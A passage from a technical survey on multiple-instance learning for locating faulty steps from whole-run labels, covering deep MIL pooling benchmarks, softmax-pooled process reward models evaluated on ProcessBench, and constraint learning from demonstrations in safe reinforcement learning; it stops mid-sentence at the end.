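Raff and Holt report that all five popular deep models they examined failed. Four of them, including Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling, had an AUC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 in testing. The fifth, a Hopfield network, is not a clear failure by their own definition, because it had not learned the bait or anything else. Its AUC was 0.495 in training and 0.488 in testing.

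Two less popular deep models passed with a test AUC of 1.000: mi-Net, which applies max pooling to instance scores, and CausalMIL, which Zhang and colleagues based on their theory of causal factors. The older methods mi-SVM and MI-SVM also passed.

However, a method that gives every instance its bag's label, and so ignores the standard assumption by design, also passed, with a test AUC of 0.998. Raff and Holt therefore say that their tests can show that an algorithm is bad but not that it is good. The AUC also measures only how well a method ranks whole bags.

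In another of their tests, a bag is positive only if it contains two particular kinds of point. Attention pooling had a test AUC of 1.000, while mi-Net had 0.000. A pooling rule that enforces the standard assumption therefore hurts performance when the assumption is false.

These results are from 2023 and use synthetic data, but agents' logs could easily contain similar misleading cues. Commits, closing messages and clean-up steps are common at the end of successful runs. A network that relies on them may predict the outcomes of past runs very well, then miss a failure in which the agent commits broken code.

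### Jang and Kwon's condition

Raff and Holt's evidence was experimental. Jang and Kwon looked for a theoretical explanation in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?* (NeurIPS 2024). They call an algorithm learnable for instances if, with high probability, it comes close to the lowest possible error on every instance as well as on bags. They assume it can already learn to classify the bags.

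Their main condition is that the prediction for an instance must depend only on that instance's own features. By this test, they conclude:

- Pooling instance scores by max or mean is learnable if the instances are independent.
- Pooling embeddings is not learnable, with or without attention weights.
- Conjunctive pooling is learnable even if the instances depend on one another, and it is the only rule they study for which this holds.

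The condition also excludes networks that mix information from earlier instances into an instance's embedding before scoring it. Language models normally do this when they represent a step, so most step scores built on a language model would not meet the condition.

Jang and Kwon tested six networks on bags of ten handwritten digits, and the table gives the results for four of them. Their main measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1. It balances missed cases against false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes. TransMIL uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to relate the instances to one another. Additive pooling weights the embeddings, scores each weighted embedding separately and adds up the scores.

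| Network | Bag macro-F1 | Instance macro-F1 | Bag AUC | Instance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| TransMIL | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Additive pooling | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

TransMIL was the best of the six networks at classifying bags and the worst at classifying instances, so a developer who had only bag labels and chose by bag score would have chosen the worst network for finding faults. When Jang and Kwon made the attention weights more even, additive pooling's instance AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.85, while its bag AUC stayed at about 0.92.

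The digit bags do not follow the standard assumption. For example, bags in one class contain a 1 but no 7, so the absence of a digit is legitimate evidence. Max pooling of instance scores can't easily express such rules, which may explain why mi-Net had a bag macro-F1 of only 0.33. The experiment is good evidence that bag and instance accuracy can diverge, but it doesn't show which pooling rule would work best on runs that do follow the standard assumption.

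A bigger problem for the theory is Sabato and Tishby's counterexample, in which conjunctive pooling can give every instance a score of 1 and predict every bag correctly, yet mislabel half the instances. Bag labels can't correct these errors, so the claim that conjunctive pooling is learnable in general can't be true of the instances' real labels. Jang and Kwon's definitions may explain the conflict. They pair each training instance with its bag's label and use the same symbol for the label in their definition of instance error. Read literally, the theorem is about predicting a run's outcome from one of its steps, which is a different task from deciding whether that step is faulty.

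Their proof also treats the loss of a weighted average as equal to the weighted average of the losses, which is not true for cross-entropy. For a positive bag with two equally weighted instances scored 1 and 0, the loss of the average score is 0.69, while the average of the losses is infinite.

Even when successful runs contain every kind of clean step, a network with conjunctive pooling can still use forbidden evidence. In the commit example, the network can score the commit 0 and every other step 1, while giving the commit nearly all the weight. It then predicts every run correctly but flags every step except the commit. Each score depends only on the step's own features, as Jang and Kwon's condition requires, so meeting that condition doesn't ensure that the scores are right. The condition is best understood as a warning about networks that mix steps together before scoring them.

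### Training the step scores more directly

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) try to close the gap in *LadderMIL* by training the network on instance labels it generates itself. Their bags are microscope slides of tissue, and the instances are small patches of each slide. They first train an attention network on slide labels. They then take the 5% of patches with the highest attention in each slide, give them the slide's label, and train the same network to classify them individually. If results stop improving, they gradually increase the share to as much as 20%.

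This can work when attention is already roughly right. In a preliminary check on lymph node slides, Wu and colleagues found that the patches with the most attention did contain tumour. But they also report that the same kind of network was weak at classifying single instances in bags of digits and in another set of tissue patches.

The labels could be much less accurate for an agent's runs. A tumour can cover many patches, but a failed run of 50 steps may have only one faulty step. Labelling the top 20% as faulty would then mark ten steps, at least nine of them wrongly. If attention was highest on a symptom, such as the search for missing files after a deletion, the extra training would reinforce the mistake.

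Wu and colleagues also claim to prove that their method is learnable for instances. They show that each score depends only on the instance's own features, then apply Jang and Kwon's condition. But they describe this condition as necessary, and meeting it is not enough, since a network that gives every patch the same score would also meet it.

Peng and Zhang's formula for the step error avoids pooling, but it has a weakness with flexible neural networks. For steps from successful runs, the formula subtracts the penalty for calling them clean if they were faulty. With cross-entropy, that penalty has no upper limit, so the network can push the estimate far below zero by becoming more certain that the successful runs it trained on contain only clean steps. Peng and Zhang saw this happen in their experiments and use squared error instead, which can't exceed 1 for a single step.

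### A baseline that ignores the content

More recently, in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026) trained networks on CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen, using one label per scan. Each scan is a stack of images, or slices, and radiologists had marked which slices showed the injury or disease. The researchers used these marks only to measure how well the networks located those slices and to estimate the best performance such networks could reach. The three data sets contain more than 4 million slices from about 34,000 scans.

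A bell curve centred on the middle slice of each scan located the positive slices better than the attention weights of existing attention-based and transformer-based networks. The curve is the same whatever the images show, but it works because the slices that show a problem tend to lie near the middle of a scan. The networks' poor results are probably not due to a shortage of data, since there are 21,744 head scans alone.

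Harvey and colleagues then added a penalty that pushes each scan's attention weights towards a bell curve, whose centre and width depend on those weights. With this change, the networks located positive slices better than the fixed curve did and remained competitive at classifying whole scans. On two of the tasks, they came within 0.03 AUC of the estimated best performance.

The penalty relies on the order of the slices, because a tumour visible in one slice is probably visible in the next. A wrong command in an agent's run may be the only faulty step, with correct steps on either side, so the penalty may not work there. The comparison with a fixed curve is easier to apply to agent runs. If most faults occur early, a method that always picks the third step may do well without reading the log, and a network's localization score is hard to interpret without knowing that method's score.

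## What changes when the steps form a sequence?

When each step of an argument builds on earlier ones, a mistake carries forward. Suppose the second line of a solution claims that 6 × 7 = 48, and the third line correctly adds 2 to get 50. The third line contains no new mistake, but its result is wrong. If the instances are prefixes, nobody has to decide whether the third line is faulty, because the shortest faulty prefix ends at the second line.

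Jia and colleagues' method, LCA (learnable credit assignment), uses prefixes to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Developers use these scores to choose between finished solutions, guide the search for one, or provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Training usually requires a label for every step, or at least the position of the first error. LCA needs only a label for whether each final answer was correct.

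In LCA, a language model reads a solution once from start to finish. After each step, a small added network turns the model's internal state into a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the prefix contains an error. This design meets Jang and Kwon's condition because each instance is a prefix, which includes the earlier text that affects the score. It would violate the condition if the instances were single steps, because a step's score also depends on the text before it.

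In one of their examples, a solution counts the ways to seat 14 delegates in a row with each country's delegates together. Its third step gives 6 × 518,400 as 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. The four prefixes score 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99, so the first score above one half correctly identifies step 3 as the error. The drop from 0.14 to 0.07 shows that the scores can fall during a run, even though the true labels never do.

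### The last prefix is enough

Since the last prefix is the complete solution, a network can predict every outcome by scoring that prefix correctly and giving all the others a score of 0. Under max pooling, this network and one that scores every prefix correctly both have a penalty of zero, so training does not favor the fully correct network.

Jia and colleagues first tried max pooling with a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they averaged the trained network's scores over 1,024 failed solutions, the average stayed near 0 until the final step, where it rose sharply. The network's ability to locate errors had improved early in training and then collapsed. They had intended to train a process reward model but got an outcome reward model, which judges only finished solutions.

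Max pooling probably encourages this collapse, because the model trains only on each run's highest-scoring prefix. The last prefix includes the final answer and usually offers the most evidence of failure, so it is likely to score highest early in training and then become the only prefix the model trains on. Attention pooling allows the same collapse, since the network can learn to give the last prefix all the weight.

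### Softmax-weighted pooling

LCA replaces the maximum with a weighted average. If pₜ is the score of prefix t in a run of T steps, the score for the run is

P = w₁p₁ + … + w_T p_T, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Prefixes with higher scores get more weight, and the temperature α controls how much more. As α approaches 0 the rule becomes max pooling, and as α grows it becomes mean pooling. Unlike attention weights, these weights depend only on the scores, so a network can't give a prefix both a low score and most of the weight. Conjunctive pooling allows that combination, which is how a network could exploit the commit at the end of a successful run.

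In a failed run of ten steps, perfect scores are 0 for each clean prefix and 1 for each faulty one. If the error is at step 6, five prefixes are clean and five are faulty. At α = 1, a faulty prefix has e (about 2.72) times the weight of a clean one, so P is 5e/(5e + 5), or about 0.73. The table also covers a lower temperature and a later error.

| First error | Faulty prefixes | P at α = 1 | P at α = 0.2 |
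|---|---|---|---|
| Step 6 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Step 10 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.94 |

The second row also gives P for a collapsed network, which flags only the last prefix wherever the error is. When the error is at step 6, flagging all five faulty prefixes instead of one raises P from 0.23 to 0.73 at α = 1, and from 0.94 to 0.99 at α = 0.2. Flagging the earlier faulty prefixes therefore lowers the penalty under softmax pooling, but not under max pooling. The reduction is small at low temperatures, only from 0.06 to 0.01 at α = 0.2.

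### How a high temperature accuses clean steps

At α = 1, even if the network scores every prefix perfectly, a ten-step run that fails at its last step gets a predicted failure probability of only 0.23. The network can reduce the resulting penalty by raising the scores of the nine clean prefixes. Only successful runs that contain the same prefixes counteract this.

Suppose a model always writes the same nine correct steps and then gets the tenth wrong three times in four. Perfect scores have an average penalty of 1.10 at α = 1. If the network instead gives all nine clean prefixes a score of 0.74, the average penalty falls to 0.50, the lowest any shared score can achieve. A developer who looks for the first score above one half would then blame step 1. If the model got the tenth step wrong only half the time, the best shared score would be 0.39, and the developer would correctly blame step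 10.

So at α = 1, a clean prefix's score depends on how often the model fails later. Scores from Monte Carlo methods, which sample continuations from each step, have the same weakness. At α = 0.2, the best shared score for the nine clean prefixes is 0, even when three quarters of the runs fail.

The rate at which P rises with the score of prefix i explains the difference. It is

(wᵢ/α) × (α + pᵢ − P).

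In a failed run with P = 0.94 and α = 0.2, the bracket is negative for a prefix that scores 0. Raising that score would lower P, because this would shift weight away from the prefix that scores 1, so training on the failed run keeps the clean prefix's score down. If α is 1 or more, the bracket can't be negative, since P is at most 1, so training on a failed run never pushes a clean prefix's score down.

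### What the theorems guarantee

Jia and colleagues prove two results about softmax pooling for any bags that meet the coverage condition and contain at most N instances. By Theorem 3.1, if α is small enough, only the correct scores minimize the expected penalty, except that scores can differ on instances that have no chance of occurring. By Theorem 3.2, if the expected penalties of a series of networks approach this minimum, then for any fixed margin, the probability that a run contains an instance whose score is wrong by more than that margin approaches zero.

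The first step of the proof is that every faulty instance must have a score of 1 at the minimum. Raising a faulty instance's score to 1 always raises P for the failed runs that contain it, and no successful run contains it.

Once this is so, P is at least 1 − αu in every failed run, where u is the solution of ueᵘ = (N − 1)/e. Flagging clean instances can then save at most −ln(1 − αu) per failed run. In a successful run, a clean instance with a high score costs at least −ln(α(2u + 1)). Coverage allows at most M of these failures for each success, so flagging clean instances can't pay if

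−ln(α(2u + 1)) > −M ln(1 − αu).

For clean instances with lower scores the argument is simpler, because they don't raise P in failed runs at all.

The inequality holds when α is below about 0.10 for runs of ten steps with M = 9, and below about 0.06 for runs of 50 steps. These limits are sufficient but not necessary, so a somewhat higher α may still work. But the proof also requires α below 0.5 for runs of any length, and the example with the hard tenth step shows that the conclusion can be false at α = 1.

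Both theorems are about the expected penalty over all possible runs, so they don't establish how many labelled runs would be enough. They also assume that the network can represent the correct scores. A developer needs to know M to choose α from the inequality, but can't calculate M without knowing which steps in the failed runs are clean. The theorems don't apply at any temperature where coverage fails, as it does for the model that always gets a sign wrong in the same kind of equation.

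Jia and colleagues change the training procedure to make the minimum easier to find. Raising a prefix's score affects P both directly and through the weights. In the example below, a failed run has three steps with its first error at step 2, α is 0.2, and the network's early scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The table shows how fast P rises with each score, first with both effects and then with the weights held constant.

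| Prefix | True label | Score | Both effects | Constant weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.2 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Faulty | 0.3 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Faulty | 0.6 | 1.06 | 0.74 |

With both effects, training raises the score of the last prefix and lowers the score of the second, although the second is also faulty. This would push the network towards scoring a run only by its end. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the weights as constants when calculating each update, a technique called stop-gradient. Every score in a failed run then rises, including those of clean prefixes, so training on successful runs has to lower the scores of clean prefixes again.

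This change raised the average score for locating errors from 62.5 to 64.3 in a controlled comparison at α = 0.2. It leaves P unchanged, so the theorems still describe the same minimum, but Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the modified training reaches it.

### How often the method finds the first error

For their main experiments, Jia and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd, a collection of 445,000 solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. They discarded its step labels, which came from Monte Carlo estimation, and kept only whether each final answer was correct.

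They tested the result on ProcessBench, a benchmark of about 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error or confirmed that there is none. A model has to identify the step with the first error, or accept the solution if it is correct. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on faulty solutions and the accuracy on correct ones, so a model that accepts everything scores 0. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model as percentages. The last column is the best score among five other methods that start from the same language model and use no human step labels.

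| Problems | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 | Best rival F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 51.2 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition) | 33.4 | 90.6 | 48.7 | 43.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 15.4 | 86.1 | 26.2 | 28.5 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 11.3 | 84.6 | 19.9 | 25.1 |

LCA has the highest average F1, at 40.2, followed by PQM at 38.1. PQM learns to rank the steps of a solution and needs Monte Carlo estimates of where the first error is. With a smaller model of 3 billion parameters, LCA has a larger lead, scoring 37.6 against 30.9 for ImplicitPRM, which adds up step scores to predict the outcome. On the school problems, though, ImplicitPRM scores 54.8 and the smaller LCA model scores 48.4.

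LCA gets these results without Monte Carlo sampling, which takes a lot of compute and is not very accurate. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that Monte Carlo labels correlate poorly with human labels, no matter how many continuations are sampled or how capable the sampling model is.

But the method misses most errors. On the hardest problems, the larger model finds the first error in only about one faulty solution in nine, and even on school problems it finds it in only half. The training problems come from GSM8K and MATH, so the two olympiad sets also test whether the model works on harder problems than it was trained on. By comparison, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 70.5 for a process reward model of the same size trained on many step labels.

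F1 also depends on how readily a model flags anything. On Omni-MATH, the smaller LCA model locates 20.7% of first errors, nearly twice as many as the larger one, but it accepts only 50.6% of correct solutions. Part of the difference between the models may therefore come from where their scores fall relative to the 0.5 cut-off. The comparison also has no baseline that ignores the content, such as always choosing the third step, so it's hard to say how much of an 11% success rate reflects any understanding of the solution.

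Whole-run labels don't show which temperature locates errors best, so Jia and colleagues tried 20 values from 0.1 to 2.0 on ProcessBench's MATH problems, which have step labels, and chose the best, α = 1. This makes LCA's MATH score slightly optimistic. For the larger model, LCA's average lead over PQM is about 2 points across all four sets, but about 1 point when MATH is excluded. PQM and ImplicitPRM had a similar advantage, because their cut-offs were also chosen using the MATH problems.

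The chosen temperature is well outside the range that the theorems cover. Higher temperatures lowered F1 on the school problems and raised it on the olympiad problems. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the number of errors in each set, since a higher temperature spreads credit over more of the faulty prefixes but also risks flagging error-free ones. The results in the table fit this explanation, because when a model misses nearly nine errors in ten, flagging more steps is likely to raise its F1 even if some of the extra flags are wrong.

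### Human labels and other subjects

A second set of experiments suggests that softmax pooling can do much better with cleaner data. Jia and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, in which people had marked the first error. They labelled each solution as failed if it contained an error, then discarded the errors' positions. This makes the standard assumption true by construction. The assumption may not hold for final-answer labels, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

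With the temperature α set to 0.2, LCA reached an average F1 of 64.3 on ProcessBench. Lower and higher temperatures both did worse. LCA scored higher than mean, attention, conjunctive and embedding pooling, and close to a model trained on the error positions, so hiding those positions made little difference to F1 in this setting.

The rise from 40.2 to 64.3 cannot be attributed to cleaner labels, because the second experiment also used a different language model, Qwen3-4B, different solutions and a different temperature. The clean labels also took work to produce, since someone had to check the steps of each solution to find out whether it contained an error.

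The same language model gave a similar result outside mathematics. MMLU-Pro-CoT contains reasoning with a label for each step, on questions from 14 fields, including law, chemistry and psychology. Jia and colleagues again reduced the step labels to one label per run, trained on about 67,000 runs and tested on about 8,400.

| Training labels | First error located | Correct runs accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
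| Every step | 77.1 | 36.4 | 49.5 |
| Whole run | 75.6 | 33.1 | 46.0 |

Using whole-run labels lowers F1 by 3.4 points. Both models locate about three quarters of first errors but wrongly flag about two thirds of the correct runs, the opposite of the pattern in the main experiments. A developer who used either model to review an unsorted set of runs would spend a lot of time on false alarms.

The best temperature here was 0.03, chosen on a separate development set. The three experiments used temperatures of 1, 0.2 and 0.03, and Jia and colleagues give no way to predict the right one from whole-run labels. A developer would probably need some runs with marked errors to tune the method, even though training doesn't use them.

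### Other ways to use the order of the steps

The simplest alternative is to copy the run's label to every step. *FreePRM* (2025) does this but adds a third option, called a buffer, alongside "correct" and "incorrect". The network can assign probability to the buffer when a copied label may be wrong. Without such a correction, a clean prefix gets the label "faulty" whenever its run fails, so the network learns how often runs fail from that point. Softmax pooling at high temperatures produces the same error.

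Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, build the order of the steps into the formula for success. Their network estimates hₜ, the probability that step t goes wrong if all earlier steps were right. The whole run then succeeds with probability

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T).

The formula has the same form as noisy-OR, except that each probability now depends on the earlier steps being correct. The position of the error is still ambiguous, because a network can predict every outcome by setting h to 1 at the last step of each failed run and to 0 everywhere else.

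Zhang, Shan and colleagues normally train on the position of the first error as well, using Math-Shepherd's automatic labels. To test training without those positions, they had the network pick the best of several solutions to each problem. Its accuracy fell from 47.0% with 8 solutions to choose from to 38.2% with 128, while taking the most common of the 128 answers gave 44.8%. With the positions, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range. This is only indirect evidence about localization, because picking a good solution doesn't require knowing where the bad ones went wrong.

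*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses an equivalent formula for the position of the first error but replaces the outcome labels with the judgement of the same language model from which it builds the reward model. It inserts "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps of a solution and measures the probability that the language model assigns to them. It scores several solutions together, since language models often judge better when they can compare. This method also allowed a degenerate answer, in which the marks put the first error at the same position in every solution, wherever the errors really were. The combined score for such marks could be misleadingly high, and the method needed a correction to limit this.

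Gan and colleagues allow for recovery as well as error. For each step, their network estimates a break probability bₜ, that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability rₜ, that it fixes reasoning that already contains one. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − bₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)rₜ.

Suppose g is 0.9 after the first step. A second step with a break probability of 0.8 and no chance of repair lowers it to 0.18. If the third step has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.7, g recovers to about 0.74. The run's label applies only to the last value of g, so a success doesn't show that every earlier prefix was clean. If every repair probability is zero, the formula reduces to Zhang, Shan and colleagues' product.

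The last step can again provide a shortcut. The network has read the whole solution by the time it estimates b and r for the last step, so it can set b to 1 and r to 0 for a failure, and the reverse for a success. This predicts the outcome whatever the earlier values were. More generally, the influence of gₜ₋₁ on gₜ is 1 − bₜ − rₜ. The median of this factor in Gan and colleagues' trained network is 0.092. After three steps with this factor, less than 0.1% of the influence remains, so the network may learn little from an outcome label about steps far from the end.

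Even so, the method locates errors fairly well. Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on human step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and on a larger set of solutions with only outcome labels. The table compares versions of their method on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of 8 to 128 solutions. The figure for the second task is an average over the six models that wrote the solutions.

| Training | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of chosen answers |
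|---|---|---|
| Step and outcome labels | 65.8 | 74.4 |
| Step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 74.2 |
| Both, without repair | 64.5 | 73.6 |

With outcome labels alone, the method scores 56.2 on ProcessBench, while a network that copies the outcome to every step scores 37.6. Modelling the sequence therefore seems to help a lot, although the repair probability adds only 1.3 points when both kinds of label are available. The outcome labels were also unusually clean, because doubtful solutions were filtered out with a large reward model when the dataset was built.

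These figures don't show whether this method is better than softmax pooling. Gan and colleagues did not test softmax pooling, and their training data differed from the data used in both of Jia and colleagues' experiments, which scored 40.2 with unfiltered outcome labels and 64.3 with labels derived from human annotation.

The table shows that answer selection is a poor guide to localization. Removing the step labels lowers the accuracy of the chosen answers by 0.2 points but lowers the ProcessBench score by 9.6. A developer who checked only the accuracy of the chosen answers would have seen almost no reason to pay for step labels.

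## How has the model been used for agents that act in an environment?

Researchers have also used multiple-instance learning for robots and other agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. An instance is usually a state, such as the position of a robot's arm, or a state together with the action taken in it. The hidden quantity is how dangerous that state or action is. Researchers usually want a policy that avoids the danger, so most experiments measure how the new policy behaves, not whether the method correctly identified the dangerous steps.

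### Inferring forbidden regions from detours

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, try to infer the region that a robot must not enter from demonstrations that avoid it. All the demonstrations are safe, so the method has to generate the failed trajectories. It assumes that the demonstrator takes the safe route that minimizes a known quantity, such as length. Any route that has a lower value of that quantity and that the robot could physically have followed must then be unsafe, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it.

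The method divides the space into cells and gives each cell z an unknown value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every trajectory then adds one constraint:

- for a safe trajectory, the values of the cells it visits add up to 0;
- for an unsafe trajectory, they add up to at least 1.

This expresses the standard assumption as arithmetic. An integer programming solver looks for whole-number values of the unknowns that satisfy every constraint.

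A robot on a grid four columns wide and three rows high, where diagonal moves are allowed, has to get from the left end of the middle row to the right end. The straight route has length 3, but the demonstrator goes through the top row, for a length of 3.83. Only the straight route is shorter, so at least one of the two cells between its ends must be unsafe. This leaves the same three possibilities as delete and overwrite did for the coding agent. If a second demonstration goes from the top of the second column to the bottom and detours around the middle cell, that cell must be unsafe, because it is the only unknown cell on the direct route, but the other cell may or may not be.

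Chou and colleagues test the idea on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. Four safe demonstrations reduce these to 256, and the inferred unsafe trajectories reduce them to 3. The remaining three differ only in two cells, and no task has a shorter route that passes through only one of those cells.

### Which states can be guaranteed unsafe

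To find cells that must be unsafe, Chou and colleagues set each cell in turn to safe and check whether the solver can still satisfy the constraints. If it can't, the cell is guaranteed to be unsafe. This takes one integer program per cell. When the only constraints are the two kinds above, elimination gives the same answer with much less computation. As with step types, a cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when some unsafe trajectory contains it and no other cell that could still be unsafe.

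The integer program is more useful when researchers add a preference among the remaining answers, for example that neighbouring cells should have the same value. In one experiment, the method recovered a U-shaped region without error using this preference. Adding a preference makes the answer a best guess, however, and it is no longer guaranteed.

Long unsafe trajectories provide little information. If a trajectory visits ten cells and its two ends are known to be safe, it rules out at most one candidate set in 256. A trajectory that differs from a safe demonstration at a single point can rule out half of the candidate sets. Chou and colleagues therefore vary only short stretches of a demonstration.

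Their main theoretical result is that if the robot moves at most Δx per step, every state that can be guaranteed unsafe lies within Δx of the unsafe region's edge. A state further in has only unsafe states within one step of it, so any trajectory through it contains another unsafe state that could equally well explain the failure. In continuous time, only states on the edge itself can be guaranteed unsafe.

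This is the masking problem again, but it does little harm here because a robot that can't cross the edge will never reach the interior. Parts of the edge can also stay uncertain. When cost is path length, no shorter route passes through only one state of a long straight wall, so none of the wall's states can be guaranteed unsafe.

All of this depends on demonstrators choosing a safe route that nearly minimizes some known quantity, such as length. A person might take a longer route out of habit, and the method would infer a danger that isn't there. In a test with human drivers in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if that quantity was at least 10% lower than for the driver's own route, and gave closer alternatives a lower probability of being unsafe. Grids also become impractically large when a state has many dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints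 in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid with shapes that a few parameters describe, and applies the method to a robot arm with seven degrees of freedom and to a quadrotor.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that learning a constraint from safe demonstrations recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not only those where it has already happened. A car that is too close to a wall to brake has not hit anything yet, but no safe demonstration will contain that state. The language model that set up an equation correctly and then always got a sign wrong posed a similar problem. For the car, the larger set is arguably the more useful one to avoid. However, a car with better brakes could recover from some of these states, so a constraint learned from the first car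 would be too strict for the second.

### Copying labels from segments to states

When someone can watch an agent and report its failures, there is no need to infer them from detours. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator divides each trajectory into segments and marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its states is safe, which is noisy-OR in another form. In long segments this product falls towards zero and makes training unstable, so Chirra and colleagues give every state the label of its segment.

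With enough data, the estimated probability that a state is safe becomes the share of its appearances in safe segments. The method flags the state if this share is below one half. Because the label noise is one-sided, the method flags every unsafe state in the data. But it would also flag a safe state that appears, for example, 60 times in unsafe segments and 40 times in safe ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that these false flags are the only errors in this idealised setting, and that they are guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single state.

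They also point out that the errors are on the cautious side. A policy's inferred cost can't be lower than its true cost, so if the inferred cost is within a safety limit, the true cost is too. At worst, the agent avoids some harmless states. But when someone is trying to find out why a run failed, a wrongly flagged state sends them to the wrong step.

### Bags made of trajectories

*SafeMIL* explicitly uses the terms of multiple-instance learning. It learns from 50 trajectories known to break a safety limit, called non-preferred, and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. Each bag is a random sample of 128 short pieces of trajectory, rather than one whole trajectory. Each piece is an instance, 5 or 10 steps long depending on the task. Because the pieces are sampled at random, the paper can treat them as independent and unordered.

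A positive instance here is a safe trajectory, which reverses the usual labelling for failed runs. A bag drawn from the non-preferred set is negative. A bag drawn from the unlabelled set counts as positive because it very probably contains at least one safe trajectory. If a share α of the unlabelled trajectories is safe, the probability for a bag of 128 complete trajectories is 1 − (1 − α)¹²⁸, which is already 99.9% when α is 5%.

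A neural network gives each state and action a cost between 0 and 1. The cost of a piece is the sum over its steps, with later steps counting slightly less, and the score of a bag is the average over its pieces. If Sₙ is the score of a non-preferred bag and Sᵤ that of an unlabelled bag, the loss is

−ln[exp(Sₙ) / (exp(Sₙ) + exp(Sᵤ))].

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when they are 3 and 1, so training raises the cost of whatever is more common in the non-preferred trajectories.

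This loss compares two averages and does not depend on the OR rule. A single safe trajectory among 128 hardly changes an average. The paper proves that the non-preferred bag has the higher score whenever the other bag contains a safe trajectory, but the proof assumes that all non-preferred trajectories have similar costs. If their costs vary much, chance differences between the bags can outweigh one safe trajectory. The method therefore relies on the unlabelled data being safer on average. It may also assign a high cost to harmless habits, such as driving in the left lane if reckless drivers mostly do so.

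The new policy then copies the actions in the unlabelled trajectories, giving each trajectory a weight of exp(−C/0.5), where C is its total estimated cost. A trajectory with a cost of 1 therefore counts about seven times as much as one with a cost of 2.

The experiments use six simulated tasks. In three of them, a walking, swimming or four-legged body has to move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. In the others, a small robot has to circle an area, reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. There are four baselines:

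- plain imitation of all the unlabelled data;
- SafeDICE, which estimates how often a safe policy would visit each state;
- DWBC-NU, which trains a classifier to weight the steps it imitates;
- T-REX-WBC, which learns a reward by ranking unlabelled trajectories above non-preferred ones.

The table gives the results for *SafeMIL* and the lowest cost that any baseline reached. A return of 1 matches the return of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, and a cost of 0 matches that policy's cost.

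| Task | Return | Cost | Lowest baseline cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 0.99 | 1.19 | 6.91 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 0.87 | 10.16 | 60.43 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.95 | 0.86 | 25.68 |
| Circle | 0.94 | 39.18 | 4.83 |
| Goal | 1.46 | 5.61 | 10.33 |
| Button | 0.95 | −10.26 | −15.41 |

The method is clearly better on the speed-limit tasks, and its returns there stay close to the reference. It is much worse than T-REX-WBC on the circle task, and on the button task it does no better than plain imitation, which has a cost of −10.69. The paper reports a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best baseline. That figure is hard to interpret because it is based on ratios of costs after the reference cost has been subtracted, and on the button task both numbers in the ratio are negative.

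These figures describe the resulting policy, and the paper does not measure localization. It could have, because the simulators record the true cost of every step, which the researchers removed before training. The experiment closest to such a test weights individual steps by their estimated cost instead of weighting whole trajectories. On the two tasks tried, swimmer and goal, both methods produced about equally safe and successful policies. The estimated step costs are therefore usable for training, but they may not be accurate, since a rough idea of which trajectories are safer could improve a policy just as much.

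The same researchers later stopped using bags. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) learns a cost that ranks single non-preferred trajectories above mixed ones, then trains a policy to imitate the mixed data while limiting that cost. They report policies about 2.8 times better on cost than the best baseline. Training also makes the embeddings of steps from the same stretch of a trajectory more similar, on the assumption that neighbouring steps tend to be alike. This probably makes faults harder to locate, because the cost is a linear function of the embedding, and so a faulty step and the harmless steps around it will tend to get similar costs.

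### Rewards that depend on what came before

An older line of work gives up the OR rule entirely. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, label each trajectory with a number, its return, instead of a success or failure. The return is the sum of the rewards for its steps, and each reward can depend on a hidden memory h as well as on the current state s and action a:

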